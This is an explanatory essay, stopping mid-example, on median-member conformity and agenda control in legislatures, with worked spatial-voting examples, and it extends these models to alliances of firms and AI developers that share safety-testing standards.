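# Median-member conformity and agenda control: how coalitions of legislators, firms and AI developers coordinate

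## Two ways a coalition can change an outcome

Median-member conformity and agenda control are two ways an organised group can change the decisions of the larger body it belongs to. Under conformity, members set their own preferences aside and act as the group's middle member would. With agenda control, the group decides which questions come up at all, and its members still act as they please. Political scientists developed both ideas to explain the majority party in the United States House of Representatives. For more than thirty years they have disagreed over which describes it better, and over whether parties there do anything that like-minded individuals would not do by themselves. Trade associations, standards bodies and groups of AI companies with a common safety pledge could also use either mechanism, though no published study appears to have estimated the effect of either among AI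 developers.

Suppose a nine-member town council sets the yearly budget of a bus service. One member wants to spend $1 million, the next $2 million, and so on up to $9 million, and each prefers budgets closer to their own figure. The current budget is $4 million. If anyone may make a proposal and all nine vote as they wish, the budget rises to $5 million, because the five members who want $5 million or more prefer that to $4 million.

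Suppose the five thriftiest members form a coalition. They could agree to vote as a bloc for what their own middle member wants, which is $3 million. The cut would pass by five votes to four, but the two coalition members who wanted $4 million and $5 million would have voted for something they think worse than leaving the budget alone. Or the five could elect one of themselves chair and rely on the chair to keep the bus budget off the agenda. Nobody would then vote against their own wishes on the budget, and it would stay at $4 million, which four of the five prefer to the $5 million an open vote would have brought.

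### Positions on a line

The council is a small example of the spatial model, which represents every possible policy as a point in a space, here a single line. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, traces the formal version to Duncan Black's work of 1948 and 1958. Black formalized the practice of sorting politicians from left to right, which goes back to the seating in the French National Assembly during the Revolution.

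A member's ideal point is the policy that member likes best. The status quo is the policy that stays in force if the body adopts nothing new. The floor median, m, is the middle ideal point among everyone who may vote ("the floor" is the congressional term for the full chamber). The coalition median, C, is the middle ideal point among the coalition's members. On the council, m is $5 million, C is $3 million and the status quo is $4 million.

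Predicting a member's vote from their ideal point requires an assumption about how they rank other policies. Black assumed only that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that a member prefers the nearer of two policies on the same side of their ideal point. If the policies are on opposite sides, the member could prefer either one, since they might mind overspending more than underspending. Models of parties in Congress usually add that distance counts equally in both directions, so a member always prefers the nearer policy. The bus example makes the same assumption.

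Outcomes depend on procedure as well as members' preferences. Under an open rule, any member may offer amendments, the body votes on them one at a time, and the surviving version faces the status quo in a final vote. Under a closed rule, members vote on the proposal against the status quo without amending it. *Party and Policy in Lineland* (Aldrich, Cox and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of rule as part of the majority party's power. Its leaders may bring a bill to the floor under either rule or not bring one at all.

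The choice of rule can decide the result without changing anyone's mind. If the bus budget were $8 million instead of $4 million, the chair could move to cut it to $3 million under a closed rule. The member who wants $5 million would vote yes, because $3 million is closer to that figure than $8 million is. The four members who want to spend less would also vote yes, and the cut would pass. Under an open rule, the member who wants $5 million would propose that amount as an amendment and win. Political scientists use the term positive agenda control for the power to make a proposal that others can only accept or reject. Negative agenda control is the power to keep a proposal from coming to a decision, which the chair used when the budget was $4 million.

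### The median voter theorem

Understanding either mechanism requires a baseline for what the body would do if nobody organised it. Black's median voter theorem provides one for an odd number of voters who have single-peaked preferences along one line and decide by simple majority. Under those conditions, the median voter's preferred policy, called the floor median, beats every other policy in a head-to-head vote.

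The proof is by counting votes. The median member prefers m to any policy on its left, and so does everyone whose ideal point is to the right of m, because m is closer to their ideal points. Together they form a majority. By the same argument, a majority also prefers m to any policy on its right. On the council, $5 million gets at least five votes against any lower figure, from the members who want $5 million or more, and at least five against any higher figure, from the members who want $5 million or less.

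Miller's chapter also shows that majority preferences on a line do not cycle. If one policy beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. The chapter further shows that if distance counts equally in both directions, a majority prefers one policy to another exactly when the median member does. An observer who knows m can then predict every free vote on the council without knowing the other eight members' figures. With an even number of voters, the result is less precise because every point between the two middle ideal points is unbeaten.

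The option m can win only if somebody proposes it, so Aldrich and colleagues list an open agenda as a separate condition, alongside single-peaked preferences on one line and majority votes between pairs of options. With an open agenda, the median member has the right and a reason to propose m even if nobody else does. Agenda control can keep m from being proposed without changing anyone's preferences. Conformity instead changes the positions members act on, while the agenda stays open. Five councillors now vote as though each wanted $3 million, which makes $3 million the median of the nine positions members appear to hold.

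Placing all policies on one line is a strong assumption. Miller draws five voters on a plane and shows four different majorities, each of which would move the same policy in a different direction, so no single member can stand in for the whole body. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge this, but they chose a single dimension because they wanted to compare their theory with formal theories without parties, which start there. They named their imaginary legislature after Lineland, the one-dimensional world in Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland*.

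### The argument over parties in Congress

For much of the twentieth century, scholars of Congress assumed that parties mattered. In *Do Parties Matter?* (1998), Sinclair recounts how that changed after 1974, when David Mayhew wrote that no theory of Congress that treated parties as units of analysis would go very far. Formal theorists then built models of Congress in which parties had no role. Party leaders in the House became more active in the 1980s, and new party theories followed, including David Rohde's in 1991 and Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins's in 1993.

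Keith Krehbiel objected in the middle of this revival. His *Where's the Party?* (1993) defined significant party behaviour as behaviour that is independent of preferences. Suppose the council's status quo is $5 million and a member proposes raising it to $6 million. The five thrifty members all vote no and the other four all vote yes. This looks like perfect discipline in both blocs, even if the five have never discussed buses with each other. People who join the same party tend to want the same things, so we should expect them to vote together even without leaders, whips or pledges. Krehbiel therefore counted as party behaviour only the cases in which members vote with their party "in spite of their disagreement about the policy in question".

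This warning about evidence is hard to fault, because nobody can infer discipline from a united vote without knowing how the members would have voted on their own. But Krehbiel also held, in Sinclair's account, that parties can change the content of laws only by getting members to act against their preferences. That does not follow, since the chair who buried the bus budget kept it $1 million below the free-vote result without changing anyone's vote on it. Calvert and Dietz (1998) raise the same possibility in general terms in *Legislative Coalitions in a Bargaining Model with Externalities*, where they suggest that a party's independent effect may lie in which bills come up for a vote. If so, a fair baseline would have to specify what unorganised members would propose as well as how they would vote.

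Sinclair answers the objection differently, arguing that a party may have helped form the preferences that Krehbiel treats as fixed before the legislative session begins. Busy members seek guidance from colleagues who know the subject, nearly always within their own party. A leader can also make an unwelcome vote worth casting by offering a project for the member's district. The standard measures of preference are also a problem because researchers compute them from recorded votes, which already reflect any influence the party had.

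Krehbiel's objection mostly does not apply to the theory that Cox and McCubbins built in *Setting the Agenda* (2005). They treat the majority party as a cartel whose members cooperate to hold the offices that control the agenda, such as the speakership, the committee chairs and the Rules Committee. They consider many existing policies rather than one, each with its own line and its own floor median. A free vote would move each policy towards its median, so some policies would move right and others left. If a Democratic majority can block every bill that would move policy right, then every bill that reaches the floor moves policy left, and most Democrats support it. The party has then shaped what the House passes without pressuring anyone on the final vote. Cox and McCubbins add that this example overstates their case, because some policies are so extreme that even the majority party wants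 to move them towards the centre.

Blocking a bill can be as simple as a chair declining to schedule hearings, a committee not reporting the bill, or the Speaker letting it wait. In *Procedural Cartel Theory*, a chapter of the same book, Cox and McCubbins quote the Republican Speaker Dennis Hastert, who held that a Speaker should not speed along legislation that "runs counter to the wishes of the majority of his majority". Hastert's test is the view of most of the party, which on the council would be three of the five.

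The council member who wants $5 million could still join the four outsiders to force the budget onto the agenda, much as House members can discharge a bill from a committee. Cox and McCubbins answer that such appeals usually take too much time and effort to succeed. They also acknowledge that their theory requires the majority party to win the key procedural votes, which may mean pressuring members. Agenda control therefore still requires some conformity, but only on a small number of procedural votes, which a member's constituents may not be watching closely.

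John Aldrich and David Rohde instead emphasise how much power members are willing to give their leaders. Under their theory of conditional party government, when the members of a party agree among themselves and differ sharply from the other party, they give their leaders strong powers and expect them to move policy away from the floor median towards the party's median. When members disagree, they withhold those powers. *Lending and Reclaiming Power* applies this theory to the House since the 1950s, from the strains among Democrats in the first decades to the polarisation that began in the 1980s.

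Cox and McCubbins's theory and Aldrich and Rohde's don't divide neatly into agenda control and conformity. Cox and McCubbins come close to dividing them that way when they group conditional party government, Aldrich and Rohde's theory, with older theories of parties that marshal their troops. But in the joint model that all four published in 2024, Aldrich and Rohde's side of the theory appears as positive agenda control. Leaders bring a bill near the party median to the floor under a closed rule, and members then vote as they like on passage. Members have to conform in the earlier vote on the rule, when the moderate who wants $5 million has to vote for a closed rule even though an open one would produce a better result for that member.

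Aldrich and colleagues consider several reasons why such a member might go along. One is a trade across issues. A moderate on buses may be among those who most want cuts to roads, and can gain more from the party's position on roads than they lose by giving way on buses. This works only if members are ordered differently on different issues, because people who are moderates on every issue always lose. Leaders can also reward members, for example with campaign contributions, or punish them by withholding a good committee seat. Aldrich and colleagues remark that a party would not need leaders if its members always found it in their own interest to support it.

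### When the members are firms

Cox and McCubbins liken legislative parties to law or accountancy partnerships, with senior and junior partners. Sin and Lupia (2005), in *How the President and Senate Affect the Balance of Power*, model factions that bargain over how often House leaders will act as if a given faction's ideal point were their own. They also note that labour unions and firms choose leaders with bargaining strength in mind. Both comparisons are passing remarks in theories about legislators, so applying the theories to alliances of firms is an inference.

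The clearest similarity between legislators and firms is that conformity and agenda control require different things of a coalition's members. For example, five software companies might disagree about how long to test a product for security flaws before release, with preferences ranging from one week to five. If they conform to their median of three weeks, the company that prefers one week must test every product for two extra weeks, while competitors outside the alliance ship sooner. Strict conformity would also hold the most cautious company to three weeks, but in practice such a standard is often a minimum, so that company could still test for five.

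Agenda control requires much less of each member. The same five companies might agree that their association will not take up the question of compensating customers after a security breach. Each company can then test for as long as it likes and has only to leave that question alone. The arrangement disadvantages a company only if it wanted the association to consider the question.

Cox and McCubbins also expect the balance between these activities to depend on how much a coalition's members disagree. Partners who want different things do not trust each other with the power to make proposals, so they keep strong vetoes, and the coalition serves mainly to protect policies that its members cannot agree how to change. Partners who agree give each other more freedom to push new measures. If firms behave the same way, an alliance of rivals with little in common should find it easier to keep an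 issue off the agenda than to raise a common standard.

The comparison between legislatures and industry associations is weakest on agenda control. A House majority decides what the House votes on, but an industry association controls only its own agenda, and an outside regulator or competitor can take up a question the association has blocked at any time. A firm can also resign from the association and do as it prefers, whereas a House member who breaks with the party is still bound by the laws the party helped to pass.

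## What each model predicts

The council example used a single status quo, a budget of $4 million. The models agree at some starting points and disagree at others, so comparing them means working out the result for every possible status quo, q. The nine members stay the same, but their ideal points are relabelled 10, 20 and so on up to 90. These are positions on a scale, not sums of money, so q can lie anywhere on the line, even below zero. The five lowest members form the coalition, so the coalition median C is 30 and the floor median m is 50.

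*Lawmaking and Roll Calls* (Clinton 2007) assumes that a simple majority decides, that members prefer the policy nearer their ideal point, and that everyone knows everyone else's ideal point. It also assumes that making a proposal has some downside for the proposer, so nobody proposes a bill that is bound to fail. A member who likes the proposal and the status quo equally is assumed to vote for the proposal.

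### The outcome for every status quo

Without a coalition, the median voter theorem applies directly and every status quo moves to 50.

Under full conformity, the median of the positions members act on becomes 30, as it became $3 million on the council, so policy moves to 30 from every status quo. This happens only because the coalition has a majority. If only the four lowest members conformed, the member at 50 would still be the median and the outcome would not change.

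Under negative agenda control, the coalition's leaders decide only whether to open a question. If they open it, policy moves to 50 under the open rule. Leaders who act for the coalition's median member therefore compare 50 with the status quo, q. That member's ideal point is 30, which is 20 away from 50, so they keep the question closed whenever q is between 10 and 50. Aldrich and colleagues call this interval, from 2C − m to m, the blockout zone. Any status quo outside it moves to 50.

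Positive agenda control with a closed rule lets the coalition median make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The offer passes if the member at 50 likes it at least as well as q, so the coalition median looks for the policy closest to 30 that meets this condition. Where that policy lies depends on q:

- If q is below 30, the member at 50 gladly accepts 30.
- If q is between 30 and 50, any move towards 30 takes policy further from 50 and fails, so q stays.
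- If q is between 50 and 70, the best available offer is as far below 50 as q is above it, or 2m − q. A status quo of 60 becomes 40.
- If q is 70 or more, it is so far from 50 that the median accepts 30.

The table gives the results for five starting points.

| Status quo | No coalition | Conformity | Negative control, open rule | Positive control, closed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
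| 20 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| 80 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |

When the status quo is at 40, positive and negative agenda control lead to the same policy. At 60, conformity and the two kinds of agenda control each lead to a different policy. At 5 and 80, positive control produces the same policy as conformity, while negative control produces the policy an unorganised body would. Positive control and conformity are observationally equivalent at these extremes, meaning that they predict the same data. Someone who studied only very extreme status quos could therefore never tell a coalition that disciplines its members from one that makes them closed offers.

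The gridlock interval is the range of status quo policies that a model predicts nobody can change. It runs from 10 to 50 under negative control but only from 30 to 50 under positive control, so the coalition with the stronger power leaves fewer policies unchanged. The interval is wider under negative control because the coalition can't prevent amendments. It would like to raise a policy of 20 to 30, but opening the question under an open rule would move the policy to 50, so it leaves the policy at 20.

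A theory's prediction therefore depends on which rule it assumes. Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman (2015), in *A Theory of Competitive Partisan Lawmaking*, point out that the formal model in Cox and McCubbins's *Setting the Agenda* combines gatekeeping with an open rule, whereas much of the book's discussion fits a closed rule better. For a status quo of 60, the predictions from these two readings differ by 10 points.

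### Who has to vote against their own wishes

With a status quo of 40, conformity again produces the council's budget cut, and the members at 40 and 50 vote for a move to 30 that they oppose. Members below the cutpoint of 35, the midpoint between the proposal and the status quo, prefer the proposal, and those above it prefer the status quo. If everyone had voted for the option they preferred, the proposal would have failed by six votes to three.

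Coalition members who aren't moderates can also give way. If the status quo is 5, moving it to 30 is worse for the member at 10, who still votes yes with the rest of the coalition. The four outsiders also prefer 30 to 5, so the vote is unanimous, and an observer couldn't tell from it that anybody had to be disciplined.

Agenda control never requires this on the final vote, but it can harm members through the policies that result. When the status quo is 60, the member at 50 gets a policy of 50 under negative control, 40 under positive control and 30 under conformity. A policy of 30 is worse for that member than the status quo, which would be a good reason to quit a coalition that allowed it.

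The member at 50 still prefers an open rule to a closed one, and adopting either takes five votes. Diermeier and Vlaicu (2008), in *Parties, Coalitions, and the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, show how a majority could choose, without any pressure from leaders, to concentrate the power to propose. In their model, legislators vote on the rules before they know which issue will arise. Each belongs to one of two groups whose members tend to fall on the same side, but the order within a group changes from issue to issue, so nobody knows in advance who the floor median will be. Debating and voting also take time that members could spend on other things, so whoever makes the proposals can exploit a floor median's willingness to accept something short of the ideal to avoid delay.

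If members lose nothing by waiting, the median member gets their ideal policy on every issue, and the distribution of proposal power hardly matters. If the two groups have the same spread of views, every member's best guess is that their own future position will be in the middle, and they share proposal power equally. A majority gains from keeping proposal power to itself only when delay hurts members and the groups differ. Keeping that power, like trading across issues, works less well if the same members are the moderates every time.

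### What the voting record would look like

Researchers seldom see q. They usually have lists of who voted yes or no, so a prediction is useful to them only if it implies a pattern in those votes. One possible pattern is the roll, a vote in which a member, or most of a group, votes no and the measure passes.

Without any organisation, the coalition's majority would be rolled whenever q lay between 10 and 50. If policy moved from 40 to 50, for example, four of its five members would vote no and lose. Negative control keeps those questions from coming to a vote. Positive control produces only proposals that the coalition median likes, and with symmetric preferences most of the coalition likes them too. Conforming members never vote against the coalition's proposal. A coalition whose majority is never rolled is therefore probably organised, but all three mechanisms prevent such rolls, so their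 absence doesn't show which one is at work.

Rolls of individual members are more informative. In *Unpacking Agenda Control in Congress*, Carson, Monroe and Robinson derive when they occur in a legislature with no parties and in one whose majority party has negative control. Without parties, a member votes no and loses whenever the status quo q is closer to that member's ideal point than the floor median is. The member at 20 therefore loses on any status quo between −10 and 50. Under negative control, the majority party blocks votes on status quos from 10 to 50, so this member loses only on those between −10 and 10.

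A status quo of 5 falls in that stretch. The coalition's leaders put the question on the agenda because their median member prefers 50 to 5, and policy moves to 50. The cutpoint is 27.5, so the members at 10 and 20 vote no and lose seven to two, even though they belong to the coalition.

The same calculation works for every member and model. The next table gives the length of the range of status quos that produces a roll for each member. If status quos are spread evenly along a long enough line, the number of rolls is proportional to these lengths.

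| Member's ideal point | No coalition | Conformity | Negative control | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 70 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 80 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| 90 | 80 | 120 | 80 | 100 |

In the column without a coalition, rolls increase in both directions from the floor median, forming the V shape that Carson and colleagues describe. Under negative control, the V has a flat bottom because members between C and m are never rolled. The coalition's most extreme members still are, contrary to the common idea that a majority party protects its most loyal members best. Under full conformity, no coalition member is rolled. If the members at 10 and 20 sometimes vote no and lose while those at 30, 40 and 50 never do, the coalition is controlling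 the agenda and its members are not conforming.

For coalition members, the lengths in the table are identical under positive and negative agenda control. Only the outsiders' lengths differ, and each outsider loses over a stretch 20 points longer under positive control. That difference would be hard to measure because researchers normally divide rolls by the number of votes held. Negative control keeps many questions from reaching a vote, so the outsiders' roll rate rises even though they lose no more often.

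Leaders might also deliberately protect the extreme wing. Carson and colleagues suggest that a party worried about its reputation would avoid opening questions like the one at 5, even where its median member would gain. Rolls at the extreme would then be rarer, and the pattern would look more like conformity.

Negative control also predicts where cutpoints fall. Every successful bill moves policy to 50 from either below 10 or above 50, so the cutpoint, midway between the old policy and the new one, is below 30 or above 50. The members at 30 (C) and 50 (m) therefore vote the same way on every bill that passes. Clinton turned this into a test. If gatekeeping is at work, estimates of members' positions based only on successful final-passage votes should put the majority party median and the floor median in the same place.

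A failure of that test counts against gatekeeping, but a pass would not establish it, because positive control and conformity leave the same gap. Under positive control, cutpoints fall below 30, exactly at 50 or above 50. Under conformity, the coalition's members never vote differently from one another. Some midpoints do lie in the gap, such as 35 for the move from 40 to 30, but the votes divide between 50 and 60. Only someone who knew where the bill and the status quo stood could see that two members voted on the wrong side. Clinton's results gave gatekeeping little support, and a comparison of rival theories by their cutpoints, by Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Woon (2005), was inconclusive.

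The most direct evidence would be the content of new laws. They should all be at 50 under negative control, at 30 under conformity, and somewhere from 30 to 50 under positive control. Nobody has the data for Congress that Diermeier and Vlaicu say a conclusive test would require: every member's ideal point on every bill, measured free of party influence; the bill's location on the same line; and a complete account of how proposals arise.

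### When the coalition's middle is close to the floor's

All of these differences depend on the distance between C and m. If the two coincide, the coalition has nothing to gain from either mechanism and every model predicts the same policy. Wiseman and Wright (2008), in *The Legislative Median and Partisan Policy*, argue that this is a practical problem for studies of the House of Representatives. They found that, over about 150 years, the floor median was on average three times as far from the minority party's median as from the majority party's. The distance that tests rely on is therefore often small.

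They also predict that, in a House without party influence, the majority party will lose more floor votes as its median moves away from the floor median. In the nine-member example, the range of status quos on which the coalition's majority loses has length 2(m − C), or 40, and halving the gap between the medians would halve that length. Under negative control, the majority loses no votes, however wide the gap is.

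A larger coalition usually has a narrower gap, and the gap can narrow in two ways. If the members at 60 and 70 join, C rises to 40 and m stays at 50. John Aldrich reasoned this way in 1995 when he concluded that a small majority party has more to gain from organising than a large one. Wiseman and Wright reply that in the House mostly the floor median moves. Suppose voters instead replace the members at 60 and 70 with coalition members at 20 and 40. C stays at 30 and m falls to 40. The gap is again 10, but a free vote now produces 40 instead of 50. The coalition would otherwise have needed agenda control or discipline to get this result, so anyone who looked only for those two things would conclude that it had little influence.

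### Supermajorities and vetoes

A bill often needs more than a simple majority in Congress to become law. Senators can filibuster a bill indefinitely unless three fifths of the Senate votes to end debate, and a vetoed bill fails unless two thirds of each chamber votes to override. In Krehbiel's theory of pivotal politics, the pivot is the member whose vote decides whether the filibuster ends or the veto is overridden.

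*When Pivotal Politics Meets Partisan Politics* (Chiou and Rothenberg, 2003) combined pivots with parties, and *Competing Gridlock Models and Status Quo Policies* (Woon and Cook, 2015) built on its models. Woon and Cook define four versions in their supporting information. The baseline has pivots and no parties, and each of the others adds one of the mechanisms already described. They call the conformity version "party unity".

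Three fifths and two thirds of nine members both require six votes, so a six-vote requirement can represent the filibuster and the veto together. Raising policy now takes the consent of the member at 40, and lowering it takes the consent of the member at 60. A status quo between 40 and 60 therefore cannot change. Outside that interval, policy moves as close to 50 as the relevant pivot will allow. A status quo of 35 rises only to 45, which the member at 40 likes exactly as much as 35. A status quo of 20 can move all the way to 50, because 50 is closer to that member's position than 20 is. In a Senate of 100 the thresholds are 60 and 67 votes, so the veto pivot is further from the median than the filibuster pivot, and the gridlock interval extends further on the president's side.

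| Model | Gridlock interval, simple majority | Gridlock interval, six votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition | 50 only | 40 to 60 |
| Conformity | 30 only | 30 to 75 |
| Negative control | 10 to 50 | 10 to 60 |
| Positive control | 30 to 50 | 30 to 60 |

Conformity changes the predictions most. In the party-unity model, the minority party's members also act as their median would, and the midpoint of the four outsiders' range is 75. The coalition has five votes and needs a sixth, which it can get only by satisfying a bloc that acts like a single member at 75. When both sides are disciplined, a body that otherwise has no gridlock cannot change anything between 30 and 75. If the coalition had one more member, it could pass anything by itself and gridlock would disappear. In Congress, this happens when the majority party has enough votes to override any veto, or when it holds the presidency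 and enough Senate seats to end a filibuster.

Positive control predicts no such sudden jump. If the member at 60 joined the coalition, its median would be 35, but that member would still refuse to lower a policy of 60 or less. Disagreement inside the coalition still causes gridlock, however many seats the coalition has. Congresses with very large majorities are therefore useful for comparing the two models, since only party unity predicts that everything will pass.

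Under negative control, the coalition's leaders first decide whether to allow the pivot game. If they do, the result is the same as without parties. Their veto adds to gridlock only when the coalition median, C, lies outside the interval that the pivots already protect. When C is 30, it lies outside that interval, and the leaders block everything from 10 to 40 that the pivots would have let through. A coalition of the seven lowest members has its median at 40, so its leaders would never need to block anything.

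Woon and Cook regard party unity as an extraordinarily strong assumption, because interest groups publicise roll-call votes and election challengers use them against incumbents. Constituents pay less attention to which proposals come up than to how legislators vote. For highly salient legislation, Woon and Cook's estimates from the laws Congress passed fit agenda power better than party unity.

### When the minority can propose and trade favours

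The outsiders in these models can vote and, under an open rule, offer amendments, but their leaders have no means of their own to win over the coalition's moderates. In Krehbiel and colleagues' theory, leaders, including the outsiders', can trade favours for votes, such as help with a campaign or support on a later bill. A member with ideal point x who votes for policy p and receives a favour worth t gets a payoff of −(x − p)² + t. Because the distance is squared, each further step away from the ideal point lowers the payoff by more than the last.

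Their legislature has members spread evenly along a line instead of nine separate members. Their main example, converted to a scale from 0 to 100 with the majority on the low side, has the floor median at 50, the majority leader at 25 and the minority leader at 75. One of the status quos they work through is at 60.

The first case has a closed rule, and only the majority leader can offer favours. Without favours, the leader could move policy to 40, as in the nine-member example. With favours, the leader proposes about 26.4 and gives favours to the members between roughly 43 and 50, who would otherwise prefer the status quo of 60. Moving policy further would require giving larger favours to more members, which would outweigh the leader's gain. The members who receive favours vote for a policy they like less than the status quo, as conforming members do, but they are content with the bargain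 as a whole. A voting record would not distinguish them from members who had given in to discipline.

In the next version, the minority leader can offer one amendment, but only the majority leader has favours to give. If nobody could trade favours, the right to amend would bring policy back to 50, because the minority could answer any bill with an amendment slightly closer to the median. The majority leader prevents this by giving every member between about 27.5 and 50 enough favours to make the bill as good for them as their own ideal policy. The bill is then 27.5 whatever the status quo was. The outsiders gain only about one point of policy compared with the previous version, but the majority leader has to give about 2.4 times as much in favours.

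Favours from both leaders affect the outcome more than the amendment does. When the rule is closed and both leaders can offer favours, the majority leader must give enough members favours to deter the minority leader from winning over a blocking vote, and often the change isn't worth that much to the majority leader. In the example, the gridlock interval runs from 25 to about 56.5, and a status quo of 60 moves only part of the way towards 50. If the two leaders stood at 0 and 100, the interval would run from 0 to about 62. More polarised parties produce more gridlock in this model, whereas Aldrich and Rohde expect polarisation to let the majority party pull policy further towards its own median.

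A policy at exactly 50 moves only if the majority leader is more than twice as far from the median as the minority leader. The minority leader never pays anything in equilibrium, because the majority leader has either given up on the change or made blocking it too expensive. A record of favours would show spending only by the majority, so a reader could easily conclude that the minority was powerless, even though the threat of its spending had shaped every bill.

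The model with two-sided favours, like negative control, predicts that the majority party's majority is never rolled. The two models differ just on the minority's side of the median, where negative control moves a status quo of 55 to 50 and the model with two-sided favours leaves it at 55. Telling them apart would again require knowing where the status quo was.

The size of these effects depends on how much leaders must offer for votes. Krehbiel and colleagues assume that a favour is worth the same to every member whichever leader offers it. If majority leaders could win their own moderates' votes with smaller favours, the minority would be weaker. But those moderates often represent closely contested districts, and a leader who wants to keep the majority may prefer to let them vote as they like and look for votes in the other party.

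## Why firms would conform, and when they leave

An alliance of firms can rarely bind its members by a vote, so applying the two models to firms requires counterparts for the vote, the agenda and the status quo. The counterparts in the table are inferred from the legislative theory.

| In a legislature | In an alliance of firms |
|---|---|
| Voting for a bill | Adopting a practice |
| The agenda | What the alliance drafts and puts forward |
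| The status quo | What each firm already does |
| The coalition median | The middle preference among the members |
| The floor median | No counterpart, unless an outside body makes a decision that binds everyone |
| A roll | The alliance adopts a standard over a member's objection |

The comparison with legislatures is least exact for the status quo. A legislature has one policy in force on each question, but five firms may have five different practices, and each can keep its own if the alliance adopts nothing. This weakens positive agenda control. A finished standard that firms can only sign or decline resembles a bill under a closed rule, except that a firm that declines carries on as before, whatever the others do. The standard therefore has to suit every firm that signs it, whereas a bill has to suit only a majority.

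Competition makes it harder to tell what a firm wants. Researchers may be able to find out how long a company tested its products before it joined an alliance, whereas they usually know less about the status quo behind a bill. But a company that would like to test for 40 days may test for only 20 because its rivals do. It would then welcome a 40-day rule if its rivals also kept it, and Krehbiel would not count its compliance as acting against its preferences. The company would gain even more if its rivals kept the rule and it did not. The two AI developers modelled in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) face the same temptation.

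### What members gain from a bloc

The most developed theory of why members would bind themselves concerns assemblies that do hold binding votes. *United We Vote* (Eguia 2006) considers a group that must decide whether to become a voting bloc before anyone knows what the assembly will vote on. Each member has a known probability of favouring change. The bloc votes internally on each proposal, and if the majority is large enough, every member votes the majority's way in the assembly.

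Pooling votes changes the result only when it turns a defeat for the bloc's majority into a victory. More members gain than lose each time, so if all members care equally about the result, a bloc always raises their combined chance of getting what they want. Simple majority rule within the bloc raises that chance most.

One member may still be worse off. Eguia assumes that every member has to consent to the bloc, so its formation depends on whoever has least to gain. In a bloc that leans towards change, this is the member least likely to favour change. In one example, four members of a five-member bloc have a 75% chance of favouring change and the fifth has a 44.5% chance. The ten voters outside the bloc are equally likely to vote either way. The table shows how often each gets the result they want.

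| | No bloc | Bloc acts on a simple majority | Bloc acts if four of five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four similar members | 67.3% | 74.7% | 70.6% |
| The fifth member | 57.0% | 56.0% | 57.4% |
| Each outsider | 59.4% | 53.5% | 57.6% |

The fifth member would veto a bloc that acts on a simple majority but accept one that acts only when four agree. Everyone then gains, although the other four gain less than half as much as they could have. If firms are similar, we should expect a mixed alliance to bind its members only on questions where they already nearly agree. But varied views do not always rule out simple majority. Eguia gives a second bloc with the same average and the same least willing member but more varied views, and all its members benefit from simple majority.

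Getting members to join a bloc is easier than getting them to stay. In *Voting Blocs, Coalitions and Parties*, also from 2006, Eguia imagines an upper house with 50 liberals, who favour every bill, 20 conservatives, who oppose every bill, and 30 moderates. Each moderate favours a third of the bills, and ten moderates favour each bill. Bills need 51 votes to pass, and without a bloc each gets 60. If all the moderates form a bloc with ten of the conservatives, 30 of its 40 members oppose each bill, so all 40 vote no and the bill fails with 50 votes. Each moderate then gets the outcome they want on two thirds of the bills instead of one third.

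Yet each moderate would do better by leaving. When a moderate who has left opposes a bill, the bloc still defeats it, and when that moderate favours the bill, it passes 51 to 49. A stricter internal rule gives moderates a reason to stay. If the bloc acts only when three quarters of its members agree, it needs 30 opponents to block a bill. If one moderate who opposes the bill leaves, only 29 opponents remain in the bloc, so it does not act and the bill passes.

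A firm that leaves a testing pact can also benefit from what the others do, for example if customers come to trust the whole industry more. Unlike Eguia's legislators, who remain bound by the law, the firm no longer has to follow the testing rule.

### When one bloc leads to another

Blocs also give outsiders a reason to organise. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) measures voting power as the probability that one person's vote decides the result. With nine independent voters, each as likely to vote yes as no, that probability is 27.3%. If three of them form a bloc that always votes with its own majority, each member's power rises to 39.1% and each outsider's falls to 15.6%. The six outsiders can recover some of their lost power by forming two blocs of three, which leaves all nine voters with 25%.

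Everyone who joined a bloc gained power at the time, but all nine voters end up with less than they had at the start. Gelman calls this an unusual prisoner's dilemma because cooperating with one's own bloc is the selfish choice. The arrangement is also unstable. If the three blocs merged, everyone's voting power would return to 27.3%, but any three voters could then gain by breaking away again. When nothing is known about how people will vote, average voting power is highest with no blocs.

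Among firms, this argument fits a standards committee that decides by vote, where rival groups of companies can each try to control the result. It hardly applies to an alliance whose members adopt practices individually, because there is no single outcome to control.

### Lobbying together or apart

Firms also combine to influence a regulator's or minister's decisions. *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk, 2024) models two interest groups that prefer different versions of a policy. Each can pay for research into whether a version works and show the findings to a policymaker, who cares only about quality and has an alternative to fall back on. The groups may lobby separately or back a joint proposal, which requires some conformity because at least one group has to argue for a version it would not have chosen.

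Groups with similar enough aims combine their research when the alternative is so good that the policymaker would need two favourable findings to give it up. The second group pays for a study only if the first group's study was favourable. This lets some pairs of groups make a case when they would otherwise have stayed silent, which also benefits the policymaker.

When the alternative is weak, one favourable finding may be enough to persuade the policymaker, and Dodyk's groups use coalitions differently. Groups with very similar aims lobby separately, since either version would suit both and two proposals have a better chance than one. Groups whose aims differ moderately form a coalition, and if the first study disappoints, they run a second and show only the favourable result. The policymaker cannot tell that a study is missing, because research is costly and the groups might never have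 done it. Groups that are further apart compromise on a proposal that only one of them researches, and those furthest apart agree not to lobby.

An agreement not to lobby is a form of negative agenda control, since it keeps both proposals from reaching the policymaker. It fits Cox and McCubbins's expectation that partners who disagree will use their organisation mainly to block proposals.

### How a median rule can drive members out

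Suppose five firms in an alliance each test their products for as long as they prefer before release: 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90 days. They agree to adopt the median, 40 days, as a common rule, but each will leave if the rule is more than 35 days from its preference. This tolerance represents the value of membership to a firm, such as its customers' trust or access to shared research.

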